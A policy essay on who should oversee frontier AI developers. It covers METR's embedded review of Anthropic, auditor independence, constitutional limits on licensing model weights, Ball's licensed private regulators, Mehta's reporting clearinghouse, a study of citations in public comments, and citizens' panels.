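METR had already shown that an evaluator can criticise the company that gives it access. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other faults, Anthropic had relied on a survey of model use, and METR thought the survey's sample size and framing were too poor for readers to learn much from it about the overall risk. Anthropic's conclusion could still have been correct, but readers learned that the evidence for it was weak.

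A November review, separate from the embedded programme, showed the limits of this kind of access. In it, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish admitting that the company had redacted a lot and that this made METR's work harder for others to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would give rivals "a roadmap". That is a serious reason, but also a convenient one for a company with trade secrets to protect. METR said, as quoted by thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the redactions covered some of the findings that had most informed its conclusions about risk.

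thezvi also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought Anthropic had probably crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its own safety policy. If she is right, somebody has to decide what to do about it, and under the present arrangement that is Anthropic. The evaluators can make a bad decision embarrassing but can't reverse it.

Working inside a company gives evaluators better information and may make them less independent. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a measure that counts both. It adds up the hours that experts spend trying to make a model misbehave, after multiplying each evaluator's hours by a weight for independence and a weight for access. Full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1.0, and using it only as an ordinary customer could has a weight of 0.2. If an embedded team has full access but only half the independence of a stranger,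 1,000 hours of work by each would count as:

- embedded team: 1,000 × 0.5 × 1.0 = 500
- stranger: 1,000 × 1.0 × 0.2 = 200

The embedded team's work is worth more unless its independence falls below 0.2. Mehta calls the access weights placeholders, and the 0.5 here is invented, so the calculation can't show whether METR is independent enough. It does show why closeness to the company isn't enough reason to dismiss embedded evaluators.

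### Who picks the auditor

A company that picks its own auditor can pick a lenient one. Under the White House accord, companies choose their own auditors and face no legal penalty for choosing badly. Illinois's SB 315, which The Decoder lists among the transparency bills that Anthropic backed, covers auditing by law but also seems to let the developer hire the auditor. If so, the main difference is that Illinois legislators can tighten the law over a company's objections, for example by excluding auditors with financial ties to the company, whereas nobody can force the accord's signatories to accept stricter terms.

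An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that the choice of auditor matters a great deal. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In the experiment, which Esther Duflo and colleagues describe in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), researchers and the state regulator randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them from a central fund and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. Auditors in the ordinary system often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was higher. Those in the new system reported much more truthfully, and the factories they visited then polluted less.

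The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. Measuring smoke is also easier than judging whether an AI model is deceptive, and few organisations could do METR's work, so there would be few evaluators to assign at random. But a public body could approve a list of evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers and send a second team to repeat some of the tests.

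### The freedom to publish software

Byrne, the lawyer who called embedded evaluators "commissars", makes an objection that would apply even to an elected, open and competent regulator. He argues that constitutional rights exist to limit what a majority may do, so a law that violates them is wrong however many people voted for it. He thinks the right to free speech covers writing software unless the author means to commit or assist a crime. He rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervision on the same grounds, because people have a constitutional right to speak but not to commit accounting fraud.

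The courts have given this argument some support. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing the source code of an encryption program. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules. A licence to publish a model's weights would look similar, because a developer would need an official's permission to put a file online. American courts are especially suspicious of restrictions that come before publication, partly because a censor's mistakes are hard to discover when the public never sees what he suppressed.

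Byrne also thinks private evaluators could help the government do indirectly what it may not do directly. His example is the Global Alliance for Responsible Media, an advertising industry group that published standards for "brand safety". The Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee accused it of working with regulators abroad and using its members' collective power to influence moderation at Twitter. Testing a model for hacking ability is different from judging posts. But if an evaluator has access to a company's systems and close ties to officials, those officials could use it to pressure the company about its model's opinions, unless the evaluator's contract limits what it may examine and report.

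Model weights also do things, which weakens the case for treating them entirely as speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that computer code is speech but upheld a ban on distributing a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law was aimed at what the program did. A court might treat a model that breaks into networks the same way. How far the Constitution protects weights remains unsettled.

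The Supreme Court has demanded fair procedure even where officials may review something before the public sees it. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it ruled that a film censorship board had to prove its case against a film and get a prompt decision from a court. An AI agency could work under similar rules, with a short deadline, the burden of proof on the agency, and criteria that concern a model's abilities and never the opinions in its output. Those rules would address much of the danger of licensing, though they wouldn't satisfy someone who thinks publishing weights is always protected speech.

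Byrne's argument has less force against evaluators whom a company freely invites, but it becomes relevant when governments require other companies to admit them, as Amodei wants. Byrne leaves room for a public decision. He says one could as easily argue for forcing Anthropic to publish its weights, as a "Second Amendment for AI", and that measures this drastic need "popular consent and careful deliberation". Neither he nor Estlund thinks that one company's insight into the danger settles who should act on it.

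### Competing private regulators

Ball accepts that free societies may limit the catastrophic misuse of new technology, but he doesn't want one agency to do it. He is at least as worried that the agency would serve others with something to lose as he is about the usual concern, that it would serve AI companies. Teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies all have reasons to slow down a technology that competes with them, and a central regulator would give them a single place to lobby. They might ask it, for instance, to require a licensed professional to review an AI system's legal or medical work. He says that elected legislators should weigh such interests against the public's, but could avoid doing so by handing the problem to a supposedly technical agency.

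He also doubts that an agency would do the work well. Government is slow to adopt new technology, and regulating AI will probably require using it. Congress may not pay for the agency either. Both parties support export controls on chips, yet the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them lacks money and works with outdated computer systems.

Under his alternative, a legislature would create a commission, with some members from technical agencies and others appointed by Congress and the president. The commission would license several private regulators after checking their competence and independence from industry. An AI company could choose one of them, meet its standards and undergo an audit every year. The company would then be protected from lawsuits over customers' misuse, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

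Private regulators could compete for customers by being lenient. To prevent this, Ball proposes letting the commission revoke a negligent regulator's licence, which would remove the legal protection from every company it had certified. Careful companies would then have a reason to avoid a regulator known for being lenient with careless ones. He also suggests rules on shareholdings and a limit on the proportion of staff who come from the industry.

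The plan answers Estlund's question better than having a company invite its own reviewers, because private regulators would get their power from a public body that could take it away. But the commission might hesitate to revoke the licence of a regulator that had certified the three biggest developers, because doing so would expose all three to lawsuits at once. Companies could also stay out of the system and accept the ordinary risk of lawsuits.

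People who never agreed to this arrangement would bear some of the losses. A hospital that lost its records to an attacker using a certified model could sue the attacker, if he were found, but usually not the developer. Ball argues that lawsuits are a poor way to govern misuse, since electricity and telephone companies don't pay for their customers' crimes. He is open to limiting developers' protection to smaller disasters. A victims' fund paid for by certified companies would address the hospital's loss more directly.

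### The case for public authority

The hospital's position is also the best reason to give a public body the final decision. Competition protects customers because they can leave, but the hospital was never a customer of the developer whose model the attacker used. It can't negotiate with every AI company, and a promise by the most careful company doesn't bind the others. Only a law can both bind everyone within its reach and give the people at risk, through their representatives, some say in the limits.

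Mehta adds that finding a danger is different from acting on it. Today an evaluator who finds a problem may have nobody to report it to except the company. A way around one developer's safeguards may also work on other developers' models before any of them finishes its own review, and an evaluator inside one company may see only part of the pattern. Mehta proposes a government clearinghouse that would receive reports from all developers and pass them to teams with plans prepared in advance. Each team would be independent of the company whose report it handled.

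The US bodies that Mehta suggests for this role have no power to demand such reports, so the scheme would start as a voluntary pilot. Mehta also concedes that politics affects even established regulators. In 2023, American officials tightened the rules for identifying firms whose failure would endanger the financial system, then proposed to undo part of the change in 2026. Mehta's proposal could be combined with Ball's, because a public clearinghouse could collect reports from private regulators.

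Amodei has himself called for a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model. The Decoder describes an earlier essay in which he proposed this along with mandatory testing, and compared the agency to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. But a company can support an agency in principle and still try to limit its power. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose criticisms thezvi lists in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, objected to a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. In Calvin's reading, the bill would have overridden much of state law and set an extremely high bar for the federal government to stop a company from developing or deploying a model. Amodei replied to him at length. Whoever is right about the draft, a company should not be the main author of the rules for blocking its own models.

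### Who brings evidence to regulators

A public body that depends on companies for its facts may end up serving those companies. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency normally has to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment on it, and consider the comments before issuing the final version. This is one of the most developed open procedures in American government, but critics fear that industry can dominate it by overwhelming officials with technical material.

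Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments on AI. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from 10 federal agencies. Removing mass mailings, comments shorter than two pages and files without usable text left 2,664. They used an AI model to extract the sources each comment cited, and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand. Their statistical comparisons between types of commenter controlled for comment length.

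| Commenter | Sources cited, compared with a business comment of the same length |
|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 times as many |
| Civil society groups | 2.32 times as many |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times as many |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 times as many |
| Individuals | 0.62 times as many |

Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mostly on websites. So businesses were not overwhelming officials with research, at least in this channel. Tran and colleagues note that companies can also use lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Trade associations cited more laws and government documents than individual companies did, which suggests that companies may leave the formal argument to the groups that represent them.

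Self-citation was common in every sector. More than half of the 779 commenters in that part of the analysis cited their own work at least once, and 38 of them accounted for about 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade associations. An official who wants to avoid depending on a few voices therefore has to watch particular organisations on every side more than any single sector.

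The title comes from a distinction between an issue advocate, who narrows a policymaker's choices, and an honest broker, who widens them. Tran and colleagues suggest that civil society groups act as honest brokers because they cite many kinds of source. That goes further than the evidence, because the study didn't record which policies a comment supported, and an advocate can cite many sources that all support the same policy. The study also couldn't show whether the citations influenced anyone, since many of the proposals never led to a rule.

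The researchers dropped 10,452 comments from their sample for being too short. Individuals wrote 8,327 of these, which is about 61% of all comments submitted. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of citations. But an agency can learn something from a short letter by an animator who fears for her job that it may not learn from a long comment with footnotes, and a procedure that rewards evidence gives most weight to people who have the means to produce it.

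### Asking the public

Other methods ask ordinary people directly instead of waiting for organisations to write in. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules an AI model should follow. The participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them through an online platform that identifies points of agreement. The organisers turned the results into a set of written principles, called a "public constitution", and trained a small model on it. About half of the ideas in the public constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own principles. The model performed about as well as one trained on the company's version and showed less social bias in tests.

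That trial showed that public opinion can influence a model's behavior without making the model less useful. But it gave the public little power, because Anthropic chose the question, helped decide which statements to remove and kept control of its commercial models. Participants also voted on statements without discussing them, so the trial measured agreement more than it changed anyone's mind.

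Belgium's government tried a more deliberative method in 2024, while the country held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. Sixty residents chosen by lot met over three weekends, heard from experts and wrote recommendations on AI. Selection by lot keeps out the donors and organised groups that critics of the safety field complain about, but a small panel can miss whole groups of people. If 2% of the population works on open software, for example, a purely random panel of 60 has about a 30% chance (0.98⁶⁰) of including none of them. Organisers would have to invite the missing groups as witnesses.

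Coalitions of organisations offer another sign of public support. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for keeping humans in charge of AI, has endorsements from the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies, alongside safety groups such as ControlAI. That range makes it hard to claim that only a small circle is concerned about AI. But a union's leaders can sign a declaration without asking its members, so even a long list of endorsements doesn't provide the mandate that a vote would.

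A citizens' panel would be most useful for answering questions that expertise can't, such as how much extra risk of an attack on hospitals is acceptable in return for wider access to a powerful model. The panel couldn't run the tests that METR runs, but it wouldn't need to. A legislature could require the licensing agency to put the question of acceptable risk to a panel every year, publish the answer, and publicly explain any decision to set a different limit.
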